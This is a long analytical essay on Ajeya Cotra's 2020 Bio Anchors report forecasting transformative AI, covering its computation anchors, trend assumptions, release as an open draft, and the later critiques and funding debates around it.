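# Releasing major AI forecasting reports as open drafts for public critique

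## The 2020 biological anchors report and what it forecast

An open draft is a report that its authors publish for criticism before they consider it finished. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted one on the forum LessWrong, titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* and usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra (2020) tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when somebody could afford that much. Each anchor is a guess, based on biology, at the computation needed. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, called the report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s".

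### Why a funder wanted a date

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a large effective altruist foundation that tried to choose causes by how much good an extra dollar would do. One of those causes was reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) put the foundation's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety.

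Open Philanthropy needed only a fairly coarse forecast. In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra said the threshold that mattered was whether there was a good case for a chance in the tens of percent of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years, which is why the year 2036 recurs in this literature. If the case held, the funder would move money towards AI risk and could place specific bets, since it could guess which institutions would build the systems and with what kind of software. If transformative AI was 40 to 80 years off, slow and broad work would look better, such as programmes for high-school students, efforts to influence political parties, or talking to people whose children might become AI researchers.

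Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Defining it by its effect avoids arguments over whether a machine has feelings or whether many programs count as one mind. Because this definition is too loose to calculate with, Cotra used a narrower one, a single trained model that would speed up growth that much if people ran copies of it everywhere. Bio Anchors estimates the year in which someone can afford the computation to train that model. Transformative AI could come sooner, through many specialised systems, or later, if the necessary data and training environments are missing.

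Open Philanthropy calls this kind of report a worldview investigation. Luke Muehlhauser's *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) described it as a relatively thorough report that gives a tentative, quantitative best guess on a basic strategic question. Bio Anchors was one of five main reports on the timing of transformative AI. Muehlhauser counted about 1,185 pages, or 355,000 words, in the series, excluding spreadsheets and conversation notes. Muehlhauser defended the length, arguing that one-off papers of under 100 pages rarely go deep enough to persuade anyone or support later work. A commenter objected that short pieces, released one at a time, would get public scrutiny before anybody committed to a long report. Muehlhauser replied that this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers. But a long report can also draw less criticism, because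 fewer people may finish it. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual summary of Bio Anchors in 2022, thought it likely that few people had read the whole report.

Open Philanthropy has a norm called reasoning transparency that partly makes up for this. In a guide for its writers, Muehlhauser explained that an analysis has it when readers can easily work out how far to change their minds in response. The main advice is to open with a summary that links to the argument behind each point, to mark which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and to state how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. The support may be a careful reading of several studies or a vague impression from some conversations, and the writer should say which. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, a report estimates the cost of some medical trials and then warns that the figures come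 from vague memories and could be off by a factor of ten. Journal articles rarely contain such admissions, but Bio Anchors has many, and they turn out to be the best guide to where it needed help.

### How much computation training would take

Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil had estimated when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become cheap, and their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this left out the larger expense of finding a program that makes the computer think, which machine learning does through training. She therefore began by estimating how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.

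The report's forecast depends on the assumption that some amount of computation within the range of biological guesses would have been enough for researchers who suddenly received it in 2020 to train a transformative model within a few years. Cotra told Filan that a reader who gives this assumption a 10% chance can get at most a 10% probability of transformative AI this century from the report's forecasting model.

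The report has six anchors. The weights below are Cotra's and the central estimates come from Epoch AI's summary. (That summary prints the weights of the short and long horizons the wrong way round, an error worth knowing about because many people read the summary instead of the report.)

| Anchor | What training computation should resemble | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
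| Short horizon | Training a network about ten times the size of a human brain (measured by computation per second) on tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on very long tasks | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
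| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of them | More than any anchor predicts | none | 10% |

The three horizon anchors, which Cotra calls the neural network hypotheses, carry 65% of the weight between them. They share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model uses for each second of human-speed thought. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and performs the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Cotra set F ten times higher, at 10¹⁶, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters, the values that training sets, and is about 3 × 10¹⁴ if the model resembles existing networks. The expression in brackets is the number of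 data points needed to set them, where K and α describe how the need for data grows with size in networks already trained.

H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately. A game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to produce a win or a loss, and in natural selection it takes years to see whether an animal reproduces. Training compute is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. With a horizon of 30 seconds and, for illustration, one data point per parameter, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, in line with the short-horizon estimate.

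Cotra named the effective horizon length, H, as her biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative model might have to learn how to pick up new skills over months, which would make the horizon long. But researchers might shorten it by splitting long tasks into short ones or giving feedback along the way, and several she consulted thought it plausible that learning to predict what happens next would account for most of the training computation.

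Cotra estimated the lifetime and evolution anchors by counting operations directly instead of using the formula. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised that about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, because existing models need far more data than people do. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

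Cotra then adjusted the estimates because no one had yet trained a transformative model. If training one cost only a few million dollars, some company would probably have done it. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, and reduced the probability of values from there to 10²⁷, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short horizon's. People who expected transformative AI within five years complained that the adjustment came close to ruling out their view in advance, and Cotra more or less agreed.

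She also tested the genome anchor against experience. It implied that training a network the size of a mouse brain, running at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, on hour-long tasks would cost about $2.25 million, with one data point for each of the genome's 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. Yet despite various attempts, nobody had a model that could learn a new video game in a few minutes as people do, so she gave the anchor low weight.

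Cotra chose the weights by judgement, partly by estimating cumulative probabilities. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute estimate or less would be enough, gave an 80% chance for the long horizon anchor's estimate or less, and put 35% on the three lowest anchors combined. She could see how someone might replace the 80% with a third, and she called 25% a defensible probability that every anchor is too low.

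### When someone could afford it

Cotra used three further forecasts to turn the computation requirement into a date. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Every two to three years, algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, up to a limit that differs by anchor. Spending on the largest training run would start at around $1 billion and double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country, about $1 trillion, near 2050.

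For each year, the model multiplies the money available by the FLOP a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by that year is the share of the weighted distribution below this product. The 10% weight on "none of them" counts as no transformative AI, though it shrinks to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs.

Rough arithmetic explains the date. A dollar in 2020 bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP at Cotra's prices. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much after thirty years, and better algorithms add a similar factor. A trillion dollars in 2050 would then be equivalent to about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or less once the trends flatten. That falls between the central estimates for the medium and long horizons, so the odds come out near even.

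### The forecast

Cotra's main forecast was a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2036, as she restated it in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She has since shortened her timelines, and Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

Other sources give slightly different medians for the same model. Epoch AI and Alexander's 2022 review give 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and a little under 80% by 2100. Cotra told Filan that the model's output was 2053 and that she had rounded it, and Epoch AI adds that a round number avoids suggesting too much precision. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, gives a "~50% chance by 2055". These figures are compatible, because the curve passes 47% in 2050 and climbs by only a point or two a year, and the underlying estimate of computation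 spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

The stated figure of 15% for 2036 is lower than the figure of about 20% in the spreadsheet Cotra had open during the interview. The difference fits her earlier argument that the model overstates the chances in the near term, because it omits obstacles such as regulation, and understates them in the far term, when researchers may have found other routes.

### Where the work went

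Cotra put most of her effort into the computation requirement and relatively little into hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) noted before disputing her numbers for those three trends. She modelled the requirement as a full probability distribution, simulated in Python, and used a separate report to estimate the brain's computation, but she gave each of the three trends a single number per year, with no range. In the draft, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had given them the least time of the four components. Her main source for them was one paper on image recognition, and she used her judgement to assume a slower rate of improvement than the paper reported. She told Filan that she had made up the ceilings on algorithmic progress with "basically nothing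 to go on". When she released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that she had so far focused on the structure and that the numbers were still in flux.

These neglected inputs affected the forecast. Setting algorithmic progress to zero lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%, and doubling spending every year raised it to 25%. Giving all six anchors equal weight barely moved the median, though it changed the odds for the first five or ten years. Yet by May 2021, almost all the criticism Cotra had received was about the weights.

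Outside readers with better data on trends in prices, budgets or algorithms could enter new figures in the public spreadsheet and see how the forecast date changed. The figure for algorithmic progress most needed replacing. Readers could do little to settle the weights, which rested on intuition, or the horizon length, which nobody had studied directly.

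## Preparing and publishing an open draft

Cotra announced the report on LessWrong on 18 September 2020. Her post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, is a few short paragraphs with a link to a Google Drive folder, a request for feedback and some conditions on sharing. Karnofsky has since explained that Open Philanthropy wanted such reports because its beliefs about AI did not exist in any form that a sceptic could criticise, and explaining them in conversation was not working. This suggests judging each choice about a release by whether it brings in criticism that could change the forecast while the author is still willing to change it.

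### Invited review before release

David Roodman, who wrote another report in Open Philanthropy's series on timelines, reviewed Bio Anchors in April 2020, five months before its public release. His main complaint was that the draft averages frameworks that contradict one another. A reviewer like Roodman is easy to find and knows the background, and at that stage the author can still rebuild the argument. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser advised researchers to seek feedback even sooner, by showing people "early, scrappy drafts" and asking about substance and direction.

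Other readers cannot use a private review. Roodman's review reached a public folder only in September 2022. People on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, then argued over whether the objection was sound, which they could have done two years earlier. An author can avoid this delay by asking reviewers at the outset whether their comments may be published with the report. Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson published reviews of a 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. According to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, an appendix links to reviews by economists and to Davidson's exchanges with the sceptical ones. Some reviewers will be less frank in public, so there is still a case for keeping a few reviews private.

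Cotra could also have waited for more review. A former researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, recalled that the foundation's worldview investigations generally took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review before publication. The recollection appears in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Davidson's later report on the speed of AI progress spent about a year in feedback and testing. Cotra released her report at an earlier stage, when she had written most of it before July and had not fully incorporated the comments she had received since. Outsiders therefore saw the framework while she could still change it, along with any errors that a final expert review would have removed.

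### One long report or several short papers

Muehlhauser and the commenter who preferred short papers both cited Saif Khan's series of papers on the semiconductor supply chain when they argued about length. Muehlhauser said he could not tell after one paper, or even five, whether Khan was making real strategic progress. Around the eighth paper, two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the key premises and the ways they might fail.

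The commenter thought the example supported the opposite conclusion. Many of Khan's early papers were short, and Khan opened each of them to criticism before writing anything longer. In the commenter's view, an author could wait to decide on a long report until criticism of the short ones had shown which ideas held up. Muehlhauser agreed that Khan had worked this way, but thought it succeeded because one author carried the context and unwritten knowledge from each paper to the next.

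So the two disagreed less than it first seemed, since both accepted that a single author or team can publish in instalments. Open Philanthropy did some of this with Bio Anchors by publishing Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation as a separate report. Cotra could also have split off the trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which a specialist can check without having an opinion about anchors. A specialist might read twenty pages on one of these trends but never open a 169-page report on the future of AI. The weights on the anchors would be harder to publish separately, because they make little sense outside the whole argument.

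### What to put in the folder

Cotra released the report's text with a quantitative model in Python and the public spreadsheet. The organisation Ought helped her connect the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could see other people's forecasts for individual parameters.

The spreadsheet let people who disagreed with Cotra make their own forecasts. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, dropped the genome anchor, made some other changes and got a median of about 2055. He adopted the resulting curve with a few modifications and said he rarely found a quantitative model good enough to edit only slightly. Another reader wrote in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that they had gone through the parameters one by one and arrived at about 2030. A 25-year gap between forecasts from the same spreadsheet looks bad for the method, but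 the two readers could at least have compared their inputs to find out which ones caused it.

One participant in the 2025 discussion was less impressed, and asked why, if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. The reader who had reached 2030 replied that working through the model had changed their intuitions, but agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Forecasters can also shift their estimates towards other people's when they see them, as Elicit allowed. The philosopher Toby Ord avoided this problem in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where participants drew their forecasts without seeing one another's.

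An adjustable model also gives the author a way to answer objections. When a commenter suggested that a scaled-up version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, might be transformative, Cotra replied that the model could express this view by putting most of the weight on the short horizon and perhaps narrowing its range from 1–1,000 seconds to something like 0.1–30. Anyone can then see how much the disagreement changes the forecast date. But adjusting the settings can't capture objections to the framework itself, such as Yudkowsky's objection that biological quantities are useless for predicting when AI will arrive.

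Cotra called the folder "viewable" and did not mention comments on individual lines. The discussion she invited took place under the post, which has 56 comments, and in separate articles. Line-by-line comments would have made it easier to correct a figure or an unclear sentence. A forum thread is probably better for larger disagreements, because everyone can follow the author's replies and link to them years later.

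### Saying how finished it is

Cotra warned that the numbers were in flux. She also wrote in the announcement that there might well be errors and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

These warnings were honest but too general to help a critic. Someone who reads that the numbers are in flux does not know which number to check, and may decide to wait for better ones. Cotra was much more specific in the report itself, where she admitted that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. If she had said so in the announcement and asked for data, she might have reached someone who had it.

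Her remark about the institutional view raised another difficulty, because the word "yet" suggested that Open Philanthropy might adopt the conclusions later. Open Philanthropy has since stated in its *Key Writings* that "no such view exists" and that its staff and grantees often disagree. But the same list presents the report as a 2020 work by Cotra without calling it a draft, although it links to her 2022 update. People tend to drop such labels when they cite a document, and this one was hard to maintain from the start. Alexander joked in *Biological Anchors* that a supposedly informal report stops being informal when it is 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

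### How far to spread it

Cotra asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter. When a reader asked about this in a January 2021 question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, she said that some people working on AI risk whom she had consulted worried that wider publicity would encourage more work on making AI powerful. Neither her manager nor Open Philanthropy as an institution was among them.

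Cotra was not convinced that this danger outweighed the benefits. She thought wider publication would help people understand what to expect from AI and give her and her colleagues a better chance of finding out whether they were wrong. But she respected the others' judgement, so she published on LessWrong and avoided anything that might spread the report much further.

Releasing the draft this way limited its readership. Ajeya Cotra said she had not engaged much with people outside effective altruism and AI alignment, and guessed that very few of them had heard of the report. She planned to seek outside opinions on timelines as a separate project, without necessarily publicising the report. Even within effective altruism, the discussion stayed mostly in one place. In December 2020 someone copied the announcement to the EA Forum with her permission, warning that she might not check for comments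 there, and it received no comments.

This suited the draft poorly because its weakest inputs were economic and technical trends, and many of the people who study chip prices or corporate investment do not read LessWrong. Cotra could have approached them directly, as Davidson did with economists. Concern about publicity is a reason to avoid newspapers and viral charts, but inviting a few more experts by email would hardly have sped up AI development.

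The limits also didn't hold for long. Shah respected them and cut the graphs from his summary, but he kept the median of 2052, which is easier to repeat than a graph. In August 2021, less than a year after the request, Karnofsky published his summary for general readers. An author who asks for restraint should expect it to last a few months and should assume that people will quote the headline number without its context. It may be safer to decide in advance which one sentence people should repeat about the report, and to include the range of plausible dates in it. Cotra had such a range. Shah's summary of her sensitivity analysis gives 2040 as the earliest plausible median and 2080 as the latest.

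### When to call it finished

A commenter who had several disagreements with the report offered to hold them until it was officially released. Cotra told them not to wait, because an official release "could take a long time" while she prioritized other projects.

Cotra seems never to have published a final version of her 2020 report. Filan was still calling it a draft in May 2021, as was Epoch AI in its 2022 visual summary, on which Cotra had given detailed feedback. When she changed her own timelines in August 2022, she explained why in a forum post and did not issue a revised report. Open Philanthropy's list of key writings includes the 2020 report and the 2022 update but no final version. A few aggregator sites say one exists but give no evidence.

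Leaving a draft unfinished can be reasonable. Polishing hundreds of pages takes months, and by 2022 Cotra may well have had better uses for them. But readers then have to piece together the current argument from the original folder, the update, the public reviews and whatever replies they happen to find. Many will read only the original. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines*, some of them from 2026. Cotra could have solved most of this problem with almost no effort by adding a short note at the top of the announcement that gave her current median, listed the inputs she no longer believed and stated that no final version was coming.

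### When people rely on a draft as if it were finished

The most serious complaint about the release is that Open Philanthropy let an unfinished estimate guide its funding. Yudkowsky made this complaint in the December 2025 post. He co-founded MIRI, a research institute that had received grants from the foundation. He alleged that Open Philanthropy and people close to it held bad beliefs about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, that these beliefs determined funding, and that the foundation promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example on timing was Cotra's median of 30 years. He recalled staff telling him in person that her estimate was representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly that view.

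Yudkowsky asked for evidence against this account. It had to show that people with shorter timelines had real power over large grants before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, or that the foundation had ever put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that staff had tolerated dissent would not be enough. He also gave no credit for public statements that conceded a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within the week.

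Yudkowsky also judged that his long 2021 essay against the whole method had "roughly zero impact or effect on OpenPhil". *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* appeared on LessWrong that December. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out, while explaining why he still found the method useful. Yudkowsky, however, cared about whether the criticism changed any grants, which is a separate question.

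Several people disputed his account of the funding. The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 answered most directly. They had spent significant time in those years asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. A 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed to them ample reason to act urgently. They conceded that their forecast had since moved a long way, to better than even odds by about 2031. But they thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse, because many of those people wanted less policy work and some wanted money to go out as fast as possible.

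Another commenter believed that most of the foundation's AI safety money had funded work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. Many staff thought grants could do the most good in those cases, and many also thought those cases were likely. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report. Even the former CHAI researcher, who accepted "~30 year median timelines" as a fair description of the organisation's view in 2020, thought that view had made little difference to grants for technical research.

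These are recollections, some from people defending their own decisions, and a study of the grants themselves would be stronger evidence. Still, they fit what Open Philanthropy had said beforehand. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the foundation ranked AI risk as highly as it did partly because of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, and Cotra's forecast did not lower that chance. A funder that reasons this way can give generously to AI safety whether the median is 2040 or 2060. So the claim that the 30-year median determined the funding looks too strong on the evidence so far.

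Yudkowsky's claim about what outsiders saw is better supported. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into AI development. If that memory is right, the shorter timelines were discussed only in private, while the longer one was published with a model, a spreadsheet and eventually a popular summary. Grant applicants would naturally take the published number as the funder's opinion. The former CHAI researcher recalled a staff member refusing to state a belief because the foundation did not want grantees to adapt to it, but that precaution can do little once a colleague's forecast is public.

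Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who joined the discussion, saw the reports as sincere attempts to work out the truth and "put their reasoning in public to let others engage". He granted that it was somewhat confusing for the authors to work at a big funder, but thought this mattered less than having the conversation at all. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were sincere, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep what funders and friends like to hear from influencing one's beliefs.

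He said he probably would not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". An author is unlikely to put that label on a year's work, but Cotra had a milder caveat available. According to another commenter, her footnotes mentioned that advisers she respected expected shorter timelines. A funder publishing a staff member's draft could move such notes to the first page and list several colleagues' medians beside the author's, so that applicants could see how much the staff disagreed.

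## What critics of the 2020 draft caught and missed

Early critics of Bio Anchors mostly argued over how much computation a transformative model would need. But Cotra's largest known error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which few critics discussed more than briefly.

### The weights on the anchors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, thought Cotra's draft greatly overestimated the computation needed to train transformative AI. He raised several objections in the comments on her announcement, and she replied by showing him which input each one would change.

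One objection was that Cotra had explicitly cut the probability of very low amounts of computation but not of very high amounts. Cotra replied that the evidence at the low end affects only a few orders of magnitude, so she had trimmed that part of each anchor's curve. At the high end she had no reason to rule out particular values, so she had given the most demanding anchors less weight. Kokotajlo also suggested that a model with 10¹⁵ parameters might become transformative after about 30 years of simulated experience, roughly what a person gets. Cotra thought this unlikely but not crazy, and said he could express it by raising the weight on the lifetime anchor above her 5%.

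These answers made the disagreement precise but did not settle it. Kokotajlo, one of the draft's readers, got a median of about 2030 with his own settings, and Yudkowsky retorted that the intuition must come first. Kokotajlo granted that his intuitions still played a central role and promised to say so more prominently in future releases.

Yudkowsky has a point about the final date, since it does not show whose settings were better. But several of the settings are themselves forecasts, and after five years people could compare them with what had happened, which they could not do with a date that came straight from intuition.

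### Averaging the anchors or multiplying them

Instead of averaging the anchors' distributions, Roodman thought, Cotra should in principle multiply them, since they all estimate the same quantity.

Suppose one bell curve centres on 10³⁰ FLOP and another on 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging them with equal weights produces two humps with almost nothing in between, and gives a 42% chance that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough. Multiplying them point by point, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one, produces a single narrower hump at 10³³, and the chance that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough falls to about 0.2%. Roodman admitted that it was weird for the answer to fall where both curves give very low probability, but defended it as the least unlikely value given both.

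Multiplying probability distributions makes sense when two instruments measure the same thing with independent errors. Readers on the EA Forum replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses. If a transformative model needs feedback every few seconds, the long-horizon anchor is false, and multiplying can favor a value between the anchors that is unlikely under either one.

The readers seem right about the arithmetic. Roodman, though, cared less about the formula than about why the anchors disagree so much and whether one account could reconcile them. He suggested modeling two levels of training together: the learning an animal does in its lifetime, which resembles training a single network, and evolution, which resembles researchers' search for a good design. Instead of choosing between a lifetime anchor and an evolution anchor, forecasters would then ask how much of each kind of training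 a developer has to do. Nothing in the replies counts against this suggestion.

### Single numbers for uncertain trends

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett argued that the final curve looked more certain than it should have because Cotra used single values for prices, algorithms and spending without including her uncertainty about them. Before 2020, Barnett had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he did not think the draft justified narrowing that range much.

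Barnett also put about an 80% chance on Cotra's hardware milestones being too optimistic. She projected that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, while one estimate for the previous decade was three and a half. He concluded that her forecast should cover a wider range of dates and be later overall.

A commenter pointed out that widening the curve raises the odds of an early date as well as a late one, so Barnett's argument should increase the chance of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter also suspected that chips designed for AI would get cheaper faster than computing in general. Another commenter, who worked in the chip industry, was more pessimistic. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years or so, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If those trends continued, building the factories would take everything the world produces by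 around 2080. That is a good reason to doubt the later decades of Cotra's price forecast, but it has little bearing on the 2020s.

The optimists about hardware prices have done better so far. In 2025, John Crox compared a later model by Davidson with data from Epoch AI, using figures of 35–60% more computation per dollar each year. Cotra's halving time implies 32% a year. Barnett was right that the inputs needed ranges, but he moved the hardware estimate in the wrong direction.

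### Whether biology can date AI at all

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach. He argued that a new method would use computation differently, so estimates of how much computation a brain or evolution used can't predict how much the first successful design will need. That design might not even have the properties that Cotra's parameters describe. On this view, Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated the brain's computing power in the 1980s, could have been right about the biology without knowing what a given amount of computation would achieve.

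Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was 30 years away. According to a half-joking law named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI 30 years out. Actual forecasts have varied more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec predicted 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999, gaps of 22 and 41 years. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that his own median was 40 years away and that he knew people with medians of 15 years or less based on the same analysis.

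Karnofsky's main reply was that the draft sets a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. If a developer could build it by training an enormous network, it should arrive by the time somebody can afford to do so. Any cheaper method would only bring that date forward, so the possibility of a new paradigm is no objection to the bound.

The bound holds only if the expensive route would work, and Yudkowsky doubted it. He mostly expected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for a human brain, would level off at about GPT-4's abilities. Karnofsky thought that something close to that architecture, with decades of extra work on methods and training environments, would probably be enough. Developments since then favour Karnofsky on this point. Developers have gone well past GPT-4 while still training large neural networks, and Alexander judged in *What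 Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the relationship between computation and performance has mostly held. Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that developers have changed more than model size, because newer models also use extra computation to reason before they answer.

Karnofsky's defence also has a problem, because a forecast that only sets an upper bound on the date is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, even though early arrival can't prove it wrong. Cotra also claimed more than a bound. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she wrote that her probabilities were most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate", neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. As a central estimate, the draft's forecast now looks much too late.

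### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander puts Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress at about 30% a year and the rate Epoch AI later measured at 200%. At 30%, better algorithms make each unit of computation about 3.7 times as effective after five years (1.3⁵). At 200%, efficiency triples every year, so it is 243 times as high after five years (3⁵). Cotra's assumption therefore underestimated the five-year gain by a factor of about 65.

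Cotra based her figure on an image-recognition paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. They found that the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, since nobody has one. She added that many readers would want to change her number and that some would want to assume faster progress.

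| Rate of algorithmic progress | Time to halve the computation needed | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, average as Alexander gives it | about 2.6 years | 4 times |
| Cotra, medium horizon anchor | 2 years | 6 times |
| Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 | 1.3–1.6 years | 9–14 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 16 months | 13 times |
| Epoch AI's later measurement | about 7.6 months | 243 times |

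If Cotra had used the paper's rate unchanged, she would have estimated a 13-fold gain, which was still too low by a factor of 18. Most of her error therefore came from relying on that paper rather than from her adjustment. Alexander explains that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced models still had much room to improve. The 200% figure is also rough, because Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests, and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data.

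Several readers saw a problem with the draft's projection of algorithmic progress, but none saw how large it was. In a comment for LessWrong's review of 2020 posts, Kokotajlo called Bio Anchors the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and likened it to a climate model. He also worried that the computation required might fall faster than Cotra projected, or in other words, that algorithms might improve faster. But his main complaint was that her initial estimate of the required computation was too high.

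The blogger nostalgebraist's main argument was that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, because any requirement becomes affordable if computing keeps getting cheaper. As evidence, he showed how far the probability moved when he changed the amount of computation available. Another reader answered that a thousandfold increase in computation added 18 percentage points to the probability and a further ten-thousandfold increase added 26, about what one would expect from a distribution spread over 20 orders of magnitude. Nostalgebraist also asked, almost as an aside, how far anyone should trust an algorithmic forecast with so little research behind it. He was glad Cotra had been open about this, but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

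Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that language models were improving faster than image models, and that Cotra had left out gains from specialised chips and their software. Yet even his most aggressive setting, which halves the computation needed every year, gives only a 32-fold gain over five years. His revised median of about 2036 depended heavily on other changes, such as a smaller model and more weight on the anchors that require less computation. Like Barnett, he expected hardware prices to fall more slowly, and he later said he had probably been wrong about that.

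Hobbhahn shared Barnett's objection to point estimates. A formal sensitivity analysis with proper ranges, which Alexander suggests might have exposed the problem, would have helped only a little. The fastest progress in the evidence Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months, or a gain of about 25 times over five years, so a range built from that evidence would have missed the true figure by a factor of ten. Someone needed to measure algorithmic progress in language models, and a request for that in 2020 would have been more useful than another opinion about the weights.

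### Checking the 2026 retrospective

In February 2026, Alexander argued that Cotra's method was right but one input was badly wrong. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. He takes these figures from Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model and applies them to Cotra's as well.

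Crox's own text gives somewhat different numbers, with growth of about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model and about 12 times in Epoch AI's data. Because the gap compounds, the forecasters' estimates would be too low after five years by a factor of about 230 on Alexander's figures and about 2,500 on Crox's. On Crox's figures, Davidson also underestimated the growth of computation itself by roughly a factor of two each year, an error almost as large as the one about algorithms.

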